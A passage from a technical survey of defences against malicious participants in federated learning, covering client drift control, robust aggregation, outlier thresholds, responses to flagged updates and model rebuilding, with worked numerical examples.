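A sudden change across all participants usually has a common cause, such as a new learning rate. When the server changes this rate, it can rescale the record of earlier rounds or start a new one. It can also subtract the current round's median before comparing updates with the past, which removes any shift that all participants share. However, if attackers form a majority in the round, subtracting the median lets them influence the reference again. FedMAST turns off some of its historical checks when the typical participant is extremely far from the record, because it is then more likely that the record is wrong than that nearly every participant is.

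A lasting change at one participant is harder to interpret. Suppose a hospital buys a new scanner and its updates move permanently to a different range. If the server leaves flagged updates out of the hospital's record, it will keep comparing new updates with those from the old scanner and may flag the hospital in every round. If the server adds them automatically, it will soon accept updates from the new scanner, but it would also accept those from a persistent attacker.

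The updates alone may not show which of the two has happened, so the operator needs evidence from outside the training process, such as a purchase record or a call to the hospital. If the explanation is convincing, the server can start a new record for the hospital and treat it as a newcomer for a while. It should also keep the old record, because if the hospital's updates later return to their old range while the new scanner is still in use, the explanation was probably wrong.

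## Limiting drift so that attacks stand out from honest variation

A server can flag an update only if it lies farther from the server's reference than honest updates usually do, whatever that reference is. An attack that stays within the honest spread goes undetected, and a wider spread allows a more harmful one. In the Min-Max attack, included in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, attackers exploit this by looking for the most harmful update whose distance from every honest update is no greater than the largest distance between two honest updates.

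Of the honest updates A to D in the earlier example, C and D are the farthest apart, at a distance of 0.32. An attacker who wants to hold back the first parameter can therefore send (0.8, 0.2), which is 0.15 below the honest average in that parameter. D sends the same update, so no comparison within the round could separate the two. If the honest updates were twice as far apart, the attacker could send a value 0.30 below the average.

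A training process can either change how participants train, so that honest updates are more alike, or limit how much any single update can change the shared model.

### How client drift arises

Honest updates differ partly because of the data and partly because of the training procedure. The difference that local training adds is called client drift, and it is easiest to see in a model with one parameter, $w$. Suppose hospital A's loss is lowest at $w = 10$ and has the gradient $w - 10$. Hospital B's loss is lowest at $w = 2.5$ and curves four times as sharply, with the gradient $4(w - 2.5)$. The best shared value is $w = 4$, where the gradients are −6 and +6 and cancel.

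Suppose the shared model is already at its best value, 4, and the learning rate is 0.1. If each hospital takes one step, A sends +0.6 and B sends −0.6, which cancel out. If they take ten steps instead, A sends +3.9 and B sends −1.5. Their updates are now 5.4 apart instead of 1.2, and the average of +1.2 moves the shared model to 5.2. If each hospital trained until it reached its own optimum, the average of their models would be 6.25.

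Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) describe this mechanism in *SCAFFOLD* and prove that it slows training even when every participant joins every round and computes gradients from all of its data. Using more data per step or more participants per round therefore won't remove drift.

### Fewer steps, FedProx and SCAFFOLD

The simplest remedy is to take fewer local steps between rounds. This usually means more communication, because each round achieves less.

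FedProx keeps the local steps but penalises distance from the shared model. In this method, which Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, introduced, participant $k$ minimises

$$F_k(w) + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\|w - w_t\|^2 ,$$

where $F_k$ is its ordinary loss, $w_t$ the shared model it received, and $\mu$ the strength of the penalty. The penalty adds $\mu(w - w_t)$ to each gradient, so the pull back towards the shared model grows as the participant moves away. The participant can then train for longer without going as far. Li and colleagues report that their method raised accuracy by 22 percentage points on average when participants differed strongly.

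SCAFFOLD instead estimates the drift and subtracts it. Each participant stores a correction term $c_i$, the average gradient from its last round of local training, and the server keeps the average $c$ of these terms over all participants. A local step is then

$$y_i \leftarrow y_i - \eta\,\big(g_i(y_i) - c_i + c\big) ,$$

where $y_i$ is the local model, $g_i$ its gradient and $\eta$ the learning rate. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) describes the ideal correction as the one that makes every participant's corrected gradient zero at the shared optimum. In the example, this means $c_A = -6$, $c_B = 6$ and $c = 0$. The table compares the methods when the shared model is at 4:

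| Local training | Hospital A | Hospital B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten plain steps | +3.9 | −1.5 | 5.4 |
| One plain step | +0.6 | −0.6 | 1.2 |
| Ten steps, FedProx with $\mu = 1$ | +2.7 | −1.2 | 3.9 |
| Ten steps, SCAFFOLD with ideal corrections | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An attacker who sends +3 lies between the two hospitals in the first row and outside their range in the other three.

Real corrections are never ideal. In SCAFFOLD's main experiment, 100 participants, 20 per round, trained a simple classifier of handwritten characters. Karimireddy and colleagues counted the rounds needed to reach 50 per cent accuracy, either with the data sorted by label or with a tenth of it spread evenly:

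| Passes over local data | Sorted: FedAvg / SCAFFOLD | 10% even: FedAvg / SCAFFOLD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 258 / 77 | 74 / 62 |
| 5 | 428 / 152 | 34 / 20 |
| 10 | 711 / 286 | 25 / 16 |
| 20 | over 1,000 / 266 | 18 / 11 |

Extra local training did not help FedAvg when the data were sorted, so an operator could cut the number of local steps without needing more rounds, but training would take several times as many rounds after the same cut if the data were slightly more similar. FedProx needed more than 1,000 rounds in every test with sorted data, though Karimireddy and colleagues fixed $\mu$ at 1 and note that tuning it might have improved the results.

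SCAFFOLD also depends on participants returning. With sorted data, it needed 143 rounds to reach 45 per cent accuracy with 20 participants per round, and 790 with only one. A phone that takes part once has no stored correction to use, so the method suits hospitals better than phones.

### Momentum kept by each participant

These methods reduce the differences that build up during local training, but not the noise from small random batches. Attackers can hide a small push within this noise and repeat it every round. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, prove that no aggregation rule that uses only the current round's updates, such as the median, the trimmed mean or Krum, can fully withstand such an attack. If a tenth of the updates look slightly odd in every round, a server that doesn't track who sent them can't tell whether they come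 from the same few participants each time or from different ones. On some simple problems, this leaves an error proportional to the share of attackers and the variance of the honest noise, however long training lasts.

Their remedy is *momentum*. Each participant keeps a running average of its own gradients and sends that instead of the latest gradient:

$$m_i^t = \beta\, m_i^{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, g_i^t .$$

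If the noise is independent from round to round, its variance in $m_i$ settles at $(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)$ times its original value. With $\beta = 0.9$ this is 1/19, so the average keeps about 23 per cent of the noise's standard deviation. Suppose the noise in one parameter has a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker adds 0.5 in every round. In a single round, this push is half a standard deviation and hard to notice. After averaging, the push is still 0.5 but the noise is only 0.23, so the attacker is 2.2 standard deviations away from the rest.

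A hospital whose unusual patients shift its updates by 0.5 every round becomes just as visible, because persistent differences between datasets remain. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (2026) gives a bound with the same structure, in which the factor $(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)$ multiplies the noise term but not the term for differences between participants.

Karimireddy and colleagues tested momentum on CIFAR-10 with 25 participants. Five were malicious in every attack except one, which used 11. Momentum generally improved every robust aggregation rule, especially against attacks that hide in the noise. However, all participants had data from the same distribution, which is the case momentum handles best.

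Momentum also depends on participants returning, since the average starts at zero and reaches only 65 per cent of its full size after ten rounds. The proof also assumes that the attackers stay the same. If different participants attack in each round, the impossibility result applies to every method, including those with memory. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) tested robust rules on MNIST with a random half of the participants taking part in each step. Most of the rules still worked when combined with momentum, but the coordinate-wise median failed under two attacks.

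### Norm clipping and centred clipping

Some attacks will stay within the spread of honest updates however narrow it is, so the server also needs to limit the damage they do. One method is *norm clipping*, which shortens every update longer than a chosen radius $\tau$ to length $\tau$ without changing its direction. FLAME uses the median length as $\tau$. Covenant-72B's developers, who trained the language model over the internet, also scaled contributions by a median length.

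If 100 participants have equal weight and the radius is 1, one attacker can move the average by at most 0.01 per round. Over 1,000 rounds in the same direction, this adds up to 10 if nothing pulls the model back. Honest updates usually pull it back. If they undo 1 per cent of the displacement in each round, the model stops drifting at a distance of 1, where their pull equals the attacker's push. With a backdoor, the pull may be much weaker because honest participants have few or no examples of the attacker's trigger, so their updates do little to correct the model's response to it.

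Clipping around zero limits attacks poorly when honest updates are long but similar. In the five-update example, C has a length of 1.14, so a radius that leaves all honest updates intact must be about 1.2. The hostile update E, (−3.0, −0.6), still has a length of 1.2 after clipping, and the average is (0.52, 0.11), little more than half the honest average of (0.95, 0.20).

*Centred clipping*, which Karimireddy, He and Jaggi introduced together with momentum, measures lengths from the previous round's result $v$ instead of from zero:

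$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (m_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|m_i - v\|}\right) .$$

If $v$ is (0.9, 0.2), the four honest updates all lie within 0.22 of it, so a radius of 0.3 leaves them unchanged. E lies 3.98 away, and the server cuts that distance to 0.3. The combined result is (0.88, 0.19). The method relies on the previous result, which, like other records, attackers can contaminate over time.

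In the CIFAR-10 tests, centred clipping was the best rule in almost every case, and under the two subtlest attacks it came close to training without attackers. The proven guarantee is much weaker, covering at most 10 per cent attackers and allowing a squared error of up to 4,000 times the attackers' share times the squared spread of honest updates. At 10 per cent attackers, that is 400 times the squared spread. Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to find a smaller constant.

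### Bucketing

The median and Krum also have a problem when honest participants' data differ, because they rely on a typical update and there may not be one. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives the simplest case, in which an odd number of participants each hold +1 or −1, split about evenly. The true mean is close to 0, but the median is always +1 or −1.

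In *bucketing*, the server shuffles the updates at random, divides them into groups of $s$, averages each group, and applies a robust rule to the averages. The expected squared distance between honest averages is $s$ times smaller than between individual honest updates, but the share of contaminated inputs to the rule can be up to $s$ times larger. For example, with 100 participants, ten of them malicious, and $s = 2$, up to ten of the 50 averages include a malicious update, so the contaminated share can rise from 10 to 20 per cent.

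Karimireddy and colleagues tested this on MNIST with data that differed between participants. In the first test, there were 20 participants and no attackers, but some digits were much rarer than others. In the second, five of 25 participants carried out the mimic attack, all copying the same honest participant. The table gives accuracy in per cent, without bucketing and then with pairs:

| Rule | No attack | Mimic attack |
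|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99 / 99 | 93 / 93 |
| Krum | 90 / 93 | 37 / 53 |
| Median | 80 / 96 | 64 / 79 |
| Geometric median | 83 / 97 | 79 / 91 |
| Centred clipping | 99 / 99 | 92 / 93 |

The *geometric median* is the point with the smallest total distance to all updates. Without bucketing, it and the other two rules that estimate a typical update did worse than a plain average even with no attacker, because the models trained with them learned mainly the common digits. Centred clipping barely needed bucketing, because it shortens unusual updates instead of discarding them. The plain average did well only because the mimic attack sends no extreme updates.

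*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) objects that bucketing makes updates more alike only on average over many shuffles. For example, suppose two hospitals treat adults and send +1, and two treat children and send −1. Two of the three possible pairings match each adult hospital with a children's hospital, so both averages are 0. The third pairs hospitals of the same kind and gives +1 and −1, so the spread is as wide as before. Attackers can do the most damage in such rounds.

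Bucketing is probably counterproductive when the goal is detection rather than robust aggregation. If an attacker's update lies three standard deviations from the honest mean and is paired with an honest one, their average lies only 1.5 of the original standard deviations away. Averages of honest pairs have a standard deviation 0.71 times as large, so the contaminated pair stands out by 2.1 standard deviations instead of 3. Flagging that pair would also implicate an innocent participant. A server that can see individual updates should therefore score them before bucketing them.

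### The error that no method can remove

Some error remains even without noise or drift. Suppose nine of ten participants send 0 and the tenth sends 10. The correct average is 1 if the tenth is honest and 0 if it is malicious. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so any result it computes is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them.

Karimireddy and colleagues turn this argument into a lower bound. Let $\delta$ be the share of attackers and $\zeta^2$ the average squared distance between an honest participant's gradient and the honest mean. For any training method, there are problems on which the final model still has a squared gradient of at least the order of

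$$\delta\,\zeta^2 ,$$

when it should be zero. The bound doesn't depend on the number of rounds or on the amount of computation. If honest participants' gradients differ twice as much, the unavoidable error in the gradient doubles, and it falls by only half if the share of attackers falls to a quarter.

A model large enough to fit every honest participant's data at once can avoid the bound. All honest gradients then shrink to zero at the same solution, so an attacker who keeps pushing the model away from it becomes conspicuous late in training. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that large neural networks usually meet this condition. It can't hold exactly when the same input calls for different outputs, as when two people finish a sentence differently. Their proof also limits how much honest gradients can differ. With 10 per cent attackers and the best possible aggregation rule, a typical honest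 gradient may differ from the average by at most about 41 per cent of the average's length.

### Evidence that drift control helps detection

Recent tests support the idea only indirectly. *Federated Proximal Optimization for Privacy-Preserving Heart Disease Prediction* (2026) simulated training across hospitals and found that FedProx reduced the average size of the weight changes by 35 per cent and made them more consistent. This should make an attack harder to hide, but it may also shrink the useful part of an honest update along with the drift. *FedXCrop* (2026), on recognising crop diseases, found no significant difference between FedAvg and FedProx with a weak penalty when participants made a single pass over their data in each round, apparently because there was too little drift to correct. A stronger penalty lowered accuracy from 98.1 to 97.4 per cent.

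Rassou and Gonzalez (2026), in *FoggyTrust*, come closer to a direct test. They divided 100 participants into ten groups with similar data and applied FLTrust within each group, using a separate trusted dataset. They then combined the group results with either FedAvg or SCAFFOLD. On CIFAR-10, SCAFFOLD gave higher accuracy than FedAvg both without an attack and under three kinds of update poisoning, and it lowered the backdoor's success rate. On MNIST it brought no benefit. Because SCAFFOLD was applied between groups and the trust scores within them, the gain may come from better training rather than better detection. They evaluated the final model and did not measure how many attackers the server identified.

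Grouping participants also narrows the spread of honest updates, because the server compares each participant only with similar data. On wildlife photographs from three African regions, an attack cut FLTrust's accuracy from 64 to 43 per cent with one trusted set for everybody, and from 65 to 60 per cent with one set per region. Plain averaging did better than both, even under attack, so the attack may not have been a hard test. Grouping also takes more trusted data. When Rassou and Gonzalez split 100 trusted MNIST examples among ten groups instead of giving each group 100, accuracy without an attack fell from 96 to 79 per cent.

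*FL-OA* (2026) examines how well honest and malicious updates separate in a system that adds a correction term to local training to limit drift, but it attributes the clearer separation to scoring only the most important parameters. Isolating the effect of the correction would require running the same detector with and without it, at a fixed false positive rate, and comparing recall.

### What it costs participants with rare data

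A control that pulls updates together also weakens an unusual participant's contribution. For example, a hospital that specialises in a rare disease might honestly send (−0.1, 1.0). If the server uses centred clipping with a radius of 0.3 around the previous result, (0.9, 0.2), it keeps only 23 per cent of the hospital's difference from that result.

DRAG, a method from Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, corrects drift by turning each update towards a reference direction $r$, a running average of earlier results. An update $g$ becomes

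$$(1-\lambda)\,g + \lambda\,\frac{\|g\|}{\|r\|}\,r , \qquad \lambda = c\,(1 - \cos\theta) ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $g$ and $r$, and $c$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. With $r = (1, 0)$ and $c = 0.5$, the hospital's update becomes (0.51, 0.45). It loses more than half of its push on the second parameter, which is the part that only this hospital could supply.

Excluding participants is harsher still. Thakur, Guzzo and Fortino (2024), in *Anomalous Client Detection in Federated Learning*, use one score to counter both attackers and drift. They divide one plus a participant's loss by one plus the lowest loss in the group, and remove participants whose score exceeds a threshold. They suggest the median score as one possible threshold, which would remove about half of the participants even if all were honest, starting with those whose data the model fits worst. They tested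 the method on MNIST with ten participants, two of which had altered weights, but this test could not show much about the harm of removing honest participants.

### Controls that attackers can ignore

The server applies clipping and bucketing, but the number of local steps, FedProx's penalty and SCAFFOLD's corrections depend on software on the participant's machine. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker can change the number of passes, the learning rate and the loss function. DRAG has the same weakness because participants adjust the direction of their own updates. BR-DRAG, Xiao and colleagues' version for use under attack, therefore takes its reference direction from a trusted dataset on the server.

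Local controls can still help, because an attacker who ignores them may send a much larger update than everyone else. But a careful attacker will stay within any limit the server can observe. In the edge-case backdoor described by Zhang and colleagues, attackers poison the model's behaviour on rare inputs, such as digits in old handwriting, and repeatedly pull their model back within the permitted distance during training. Norm clipping therefore leaves their update unchanged, and few honest participants have data that would undo the backdoor.

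SCAFFOLD gives attackers a second route because participants send the change in their correction term along with the update. With 100 participants, an attacker who reports a change of 100 in one parameter raises the shared correction $c$ by 1 for that parameter. Every honest participant then adds 1 to that parameter's gradient at each local step, so all honest updates shift together and none stands out. The server can prevent this by calculating each correction from the update itself, since it knows the learning rate and the number of steps it prescribed. It can calculate momentum the same way from the updates it has received, if it can tell which ones came from the same participant.

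## Setting the threshold and acting on a flag

The server flags an update when its anomaly score exceeds a set limit. A low limit catches more attackers but also flags more honest participants. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, a manual for quality-control engineers, recommend loose rules for finding values to investigate and strict ones for deciding which values to discard. A server can likewise use one limit to select updates for closer inspection and a higher one to exclude them.

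### Three standard deviations

The most familiar rule flags any score more than three standard deviations from the mean. In a normal distribution, only 0.27 per cent of values lie that far out. With ten participants, however, the rule can never flag anybody. Suppose nine participants score 0 and the tenth scores 100. The mean is 10 and the sample standard deviation is 31.6, so the tenth lies 90/31.6 = 2.85 standard deviations from the mean. If it scored a million, the answer would still be 2.85, because an extreme score increases the standard deviation in proportion. Among $n$ values, none can lie more than

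$$\frac{n-1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

sample standard deviations from the mean. This maximum is 1.79 for five participants and 2.85 for ten, and it first exceeds 3 with eleven.

Larger groups have the same problem when there are several attackers, because each one increases the standard deviation that the server uses to judge the others. If $k$ attackers share one extreme score, each lies at most $\sqrt{(n-k)(n-1)/(kn)}$ standard deviations from the mean. For two attackers among ten, this limit is 1.90. For ten among 100, it is 2.98, so the rule misses all ten, however extreme their shared score is. Statisticians call this effect *masking*.

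One remedy is to remove extreme values one at a time. Iglewicz and Hoaglin use an example with ten values, which could be the distances of ten hospitals' updates from a reference: 2.1, 2.1, 2.3, 2.3, 2.4, 2.5, 2.6, 2.6, 8.2 and 8.3. The highest is only 1.91 standard deviations from the mean. Grubbs' test finds no outlier because this is below its critical value, which depends on the group's size and is about 2.3 here. NIST's *Grubbs' Test for Outliers*, from the handbook of the US standards institute, recommends other tests when there may be more than one outlier. In one of these, the generalized ESD test, which NIST also describes, the server removes the farthest value, recalculates the mean and standard deviation, and repeats this up to a maximum number of removals. Without the 8.3, the 8.2 is 2.65 standard deviations from the mean of the remaining nine values. The critical value is now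 about 2.2, so the test identifies both 8.2 and 8.3 as outliers. The server has to choose the maximum in advance, which means guessing how many attackers there could be.

### Medians and quartiles

The server can also replace the mean and standard deviation with measures that a few extreme scores barely affect. For each score $x_i$, Iglewicz and Hoaglin calculate

$$M_i = \frac{0.6745\,(x_i - \text{median})}{\text{MAD}} ,$$

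where MAD is the median absolute deviation, and flag values beyond ±3.5. The constant makes $M_i$ comparable to an ordinary number of standard deviations when the data are normal. In the example, the median is 2.45 and the MAD is 0.15, so 8.2 and 8.3 score about 26.

*Tukey's fences* use the quartiles, which mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the values. The distance between them is the interquartile range, and the rule flags anything more than 1.5 times that range outside them. Here the quartiles are 2.3 and 2.6, so the upper fence is 2.6 + 1.5 × 0.3 = 3.05. The three rules set very different upper limits for the same ten scores:

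| Rule | Upper limit | Result for 8.2 and 8.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean plus three standard deviations | 11.0 | not flagged |
| Median and MAD | 3.2 | flagged |
| Tukey's fences | 3.05 | flagged |

With ten participants, the median and the MAD stay within the spread of the honest scores even if four participants are malicious. Tukey's fences tolerate only two, because the upper quartile of ten values is the third-highest value, which a third attacker would set.

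Tukey's fences also produce many false alarms. When all the data come from one normal distribution, they flag at least one value in 19.8 per cent of groups of ten and 52.3 per cent of groups of 100. A server with 100 honest participants would therefore raise an alarm in more than half of its rounds. With fences at three times the interquartile range, these rates fall to 2.6 and 0.3 per cent respectively. Iglewicz and Hoaglin treat the narrower fences as an exploratory tool and the wider ones as a conservative test.

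When most scores are nearly equal, the MAD can be so small that a modest deviation exceeds the limit. In another of their examples, eight of ten values lie between 0.89 and 1.11, and the MAD is only 0.035, so the value 0.76 gets a score of −4.7, well past the limit. If these values were update lengths, a hospital that had learned slightly less than the others would be flagged.

### Percentiles from honest rounds

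If the server has a record of honest scores, it can use *conformal prediction* to set a limit from their ranks, without assuming a normal distribution or any other particular shape. Suppose the record contains 99 honest scores and a new honest update arrives. If its score is equally likely to take any place among the 100, it has a 5 per cent chance of being one of the five highest. A limit at the 95th-lowest recorded score therefore gives a false positive rate of 5 per cent. The server needs at least 19 recorded scores for a rate of 5 per cent and 99 for a rate of 1 per cent.

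The guarantee assumes that honest scores are *exchangeable*, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. This assumption fails if typical scores change during training, so the choice of rounds for the record matters. It also fails if some participants regularly score higher than others. A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent is also only an average, so among 20 honest hospitals, the server could flag the same one in every round and never flag the other 19.

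*Governance-Aware Federated Learning for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Janardhan, S and colleagues, 2026) combines a percentile with the median and the MAD. The server measures each update's distance from the coordinate-wise median and standardises it much as Iglewicz and Hoaglin do. The limit is the 95th percentile of the standardised distances from attack-free calibration rounds, which came to 2.9. In a simulation with ten participants, the server flagged every malicious update, though these were crude, with their signs reversed and their size tripled. When participants had different data, it also flagged 9.68 per cent of honest updates, almost twice the intended 5 per cent. This is probably because some of the calibration rounds used evenly distributed data, which lowered the limit.

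### SD-CSFL

*SD-CSFL*, by Alharbi, Kerim and colleagues, presents a detector that needs no data from participants. The server uses an image generator to make stylised pictures of every kind of object the model should recognise, about 14,000 to 20,000 pictures in the experiments. It runs each submitted model on them and scores the participant by the average *entropy* of the predictions, which is high when the model is unsure. With ten classes, entropy ranges from 0, when the model is completely certain, to 2.30, when it rates all classes equally likely.

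Alharbi and colleagues describe the pictures as calibration data, but the server uses them only to calculate scores. It takes the limits from the scores that participants receive in the same round. For a "false positive budget" $\delta$, it flags everything below the $\delta/2$ quantile or above the $1 - \delta/2$ quantile. The main experiments use $\delta = 0.6$, so the server accepts only scores between the 30th and 70th percentiles. The table compares this rule with limits based on the median and standard deviation, when 40 per cent of participants are malicious. Each entry gives the percentage of honest participants flagged, then of malicious ones:

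| Accepted range | Moderately uneven data | Very uneven data |
|---|---|---|
| Median ± 1.5 standard deviations | 2 / 50 | 9 / 45 |
| Median ± 0.5 standard deviations | 6 / 93 | 18 / 67 |
| 30th to 70th percentile | 17 / 100 | 20 / 100 |

Alharbi and colleagues report that the percentile rule found every attacker, with better accuracy and fewer successful backdoors than the defences they compared. But their figures do not match the published rule, which flags 18 of the 30 participants in every round. Even if those 18 include all 12 attackers, the other six are honest, which is 33 per cent of the 18 honest participants, not the reported 17 per cent. The percentages may have been calculated differently, or the software may differ from the description. The rule would also flag 18 participants if there were no attackers.

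The guarantee offers little protection to honest participants. It limits the false positive rate to $\delta$ if honest scores are approximately exchangeable, but here $\delta$ is 60 per cent. It also does not account for the effect of attackers on the percentiles. If all 12 attackers scored in the middle of the range, they would fill the accepted band and the server would flag all 18 honest participants, even if the honest scores were perfectly exchangeable.

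### CustodianFL

A rule that always flags somebody does the most harm when there is no attack. *Kick Bad Guys Out!*, by Han, Wu and colleagues, therefore proposes a two-stage method called CustodianFL. In the first stage, the server computes the cosine similarity of each submitted model to the last shared model and to the same participant's previous model. If all the similarities are above a threshold, the server accepts every model. If any falls below, it moves to the second stage, where it measures each model's distance from the last shared model and removes those whose distance exceeds $\mu + \lambda\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances. Cryptographic proofs let participants check that the server followed these steps.

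Han and colleagues call the second stage a "3σ rule", but their default $\lambda$ is 0.5. Masking explains this low value. Most of their tests had ten participants, and if four of the ten are attackers with the same score, none of them can be more than 1.16 standard deviations from the mean. For example, if six honest models have a distance of 1 and four malicious ones a distance of 5, the mean is 2.6 and the standard deviation is 2.07. The limit would be 8.8 with $\lambda = 3$, so the server would remove nobody. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.5 reduces the limit to 3.6, and the server removes exactly the four attackers.

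When all participants are honest, the same setting of $\lambda = 0.5$ is too strict. In a normal distribution, 31 per cent of values lie more than half a standard deviation above the mean, so the server would remove about three in ten honest participants. Han and colleagues prove an upper bound on this error that falls rapidly as $\lambda$ grows, but the bound is 70 per cent at $\lambda = 0.5$. The second stage is therefore safe only if the first stage rarely triggers it by mistake.

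With a cosine threshold of 0.5, the first stage was right in at least 93 per cent of rounds. Four of the ten participants in that test were malicious, so the figure mainly reflects how well the server recognised attacks and is a weaker measure of how often it would suspect an honest group. The threshold is also very permissive because the server compares models rather than updates. If the shared model has a length of 10 and a participant adds a perpendicular change of length 1, the cosine is still 0.995. The change would need a length of about 17 to lower the cosine to 0.5, so a careful attacker would probably never trigger the second stage.

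Han and colleagues report accuracy close to that of attack-free training against random weights, weights set to zero, flipped labels and model replacement, including when attacks occurred in only some rounds. They assume at least half of the participants are honest. For flipped labels they set $\lambda$ to 2 and call this a tighter boundary, but it is looser and removes fewer models. An operator would not know which attack to expect, so they would have to choose one value of $\lambda$ for all of them.

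### What one flag is worth

How far to trust a flag depends on how common attackers are. Suppose that two of 100 participants are malicious, and that the detector has a recall of 95 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent. On average, it flags 1.9 malicious participants and 4.9 honest ones. Only 1.9/6.8, or 28 per cent, of the flagged participants are malicious. Perfect recall would raise this to just 29 per cent. A lower false positive rate makes much more difference, as the table shows for a recall of 95 per cent:

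| Share of participants who are malicious | 5% false positives | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 2% | 28% | 66% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 49% |

Many experiments make between 20 and 40 per cent of participants malicious. A flag from the same detector would be correct much less often in a real system with few attackers.

A 28 per cent chance of malice may be enough to justify leaving out one update. Let $h$ be the harm from accepting a malicious update and $c$ the harm from rejecting an honest one. Rejecting the update is better when the probability that it is malicious is above $c/(c+h)$. If accepting a malicious update does ten times as much harm as rejecting an honest one, this threshold is 9 per cent. The threshold for a ban can be much higher. If expelling an innocent hospital does nine times as much harm as keeping an attacker under supervision, the operator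 should be at least 90 per cent sure of malice before expelling a participant.

### Repeated flags

The server can become more certain by counting flags over many rounds. SENTINEL, the detector for training over the internet, keeps a count of violations for this purpose. Suppose the false positive rate is 1 per cent per round and errors are independent. Over 100 rounds, an honest participant collects one flag on average. Its chance of collecting five or more is

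$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{4} \binom{100}{k}\, 0.01^k\, 0.99^{100-k} \approx 0.0034 ,$$

or about 0.3 per cent. An attacker whom the server catches in only one round out of ten has a 98 per cent chance of reaching five flags. With two such attackers among 100 participants, about 85 per cent of those with five or more flags would be malicious. A detector that is weak in any single round can thus become useful over a long training run.

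This calculation fails if the server repeatedly flags the same honest participants. Suppose it flags two of the 98 honest participants in 49 per cent of rounds and never flags the other 96. The average false positive rate is still 1 per cent, but both participants will almost certainly pass five flags. The list would then contain two attackers and two honest participants, and further rounds would not separate them. Subramanian and colleagues found a similar concentration of false rejections when they tested FedMAST.

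The results from Janardhan and colleagues also suggest, though the numbers are small, that an honest participant is much more likely to be flagged if it has been flagged before. Their server quarantines a participant after unusual scores in two consecutive rounds. If errors were independent at a rate of 9.68 per cent, an honest participant would be flagged in both of two particular rounds 0.9 per cent of the time. Across five runs with ten honest participants each, the server should therefore have quarantined about 0.5 participants on average. In the final round of those runs, it had quarantined four.

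### Choosing a response

The server can respond in several ways, and the more drastic ones need stronger evidence:

| Response | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Clip the update | It is too long but otherwise ordinary | No effect on short, harmful updates |
| Reduce its weight | One isolated flag | An attacker can send a larger update to compensate |
| Skip the whole round | Most updates look wrong, or none passes | Attackers can stall training |
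| Quarantine the participant | Repeated flags or a failed identity check | The model learns nothing from its data meanwhile |
| Ban the participant | Evidence from outside the scores | Hard to undo, and easy to evade with a new identity |
| Roll the model back | The attack has done damage and its start is known | Honest progress is lost |
| Rebuild the model | A long attack by participants the server has identified | Requires a record of all updates |

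Clipping and weighting work best together. If the server halves a participant's weight without limiting the length of its update, an attacker can cancel the reduction by doubling the update. Skipping an occasional round does little harm, but a server that skipped every round with a flag would soon stop making progress. If each honest participant had an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged in a round, the server would lose 40 per cent of rounds with ten honest participants and 99 per cent with 100.

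Janardhan and colleagues treat a high score as evidence that an update is unusual, and not as proof of malice. An isolated flag leads to monitoring and a lower weight. Quarantine requires either a second flag in the next round or a failure of another kind, such as an invalid signature or a false report about the model's fairness. The server also keeps a trust value for each participant, which starts at 0.5, and updates it every round by

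$$T_{\text{new}} = 0.7\,T_{\text{old}} + 0.3\,Q ,$$

where $Q$ combines the anomaly score with checks on compliance, fairness and the consistency of the model's explanations. A participant's weight is proportional to its number of examples times $0.05 + 0.95\,T$. Old mistakes therefore gradually lose their effect, and a participant can earn its way back.

By the end of 25 rounds, honest participants had an average trust of 0.74 and malicious ones 0.35. Together with quarantine, this cut the average weight of a malicious participant from 10 per cent to 0.37 per cent. Accuracy was 84.0 per cent, compared with 84.1 per cent for plain averaging under the same attack. The experiment shows that the server can find crude attackers and remove their influence, but the attack was too weak to show whether doing so protects a model.

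One check was almost useless as evidence of an attack. It penalised any model whose rate of positive predictions differed between men and women by more than 0.10. The ordinary shared model already had a difference of about 0.18, so the server intervened against honest participants 99.8 per cent of the time, even with evenly distributed data and no attackers.

### Rolling back and rebuilding

The effects of an attacker's updates remain in the shared model after the server removes the attacker. The simplest repair is to restore a saved model from before the attack, but the first flag may come long after the attack began. If the server catches an attacker in one round out of ten, it would have to go back 29 rounds from the first flag to be 95 per cent sure of reaching a clean model, and it would lose all honest updates made since then.

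FedRecover, which Cao, Jia and two co-authors presented in 2022, rebuilds the model without asking participants to repeat all their training. The server stores every shared model and every update as training proceeds. After identifying the attackers, it starts again from a fresh model and leaves them out. For each remaining participant $i$, it estimates the update that the participant would have sent in the new run:

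$$\hat g_i^{\,t} = g_i^t + H_i\,(\hat w_t - w_t) .$$

Here $g_i^t$ is the stored update, expressed as a gradient, $w_t$ is the old shared model, $\hat w_t$ is the rebuilt one, and $H_i$ is an estimate of the curvature. This is the same idea as FLDetector's forecast, except that the server corrects for the distance between two training runs instead of two rounds.

The estimates become less accurate as the rebuilt model moves away from the old one, so participants compute exact updates in the first few rounds, at intervals after that, and at the end. Hospitals can usually do this, but most phones from the original run will be unavailable. Storage is another constraint. For a model with 11 million parameters of four bytes each, updates from ten hospitals over 100 rounds take up 44 gigabytes, while updates from 1,000 phones per round over 1,000 rounds would take up 44 terabytes. The stored updates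 may also reveal private data. The rebuilt model still carries the influence of any attackers the server missed, and it loses the contributions of any honest participants the server wrongly removed.

### Records and appeals

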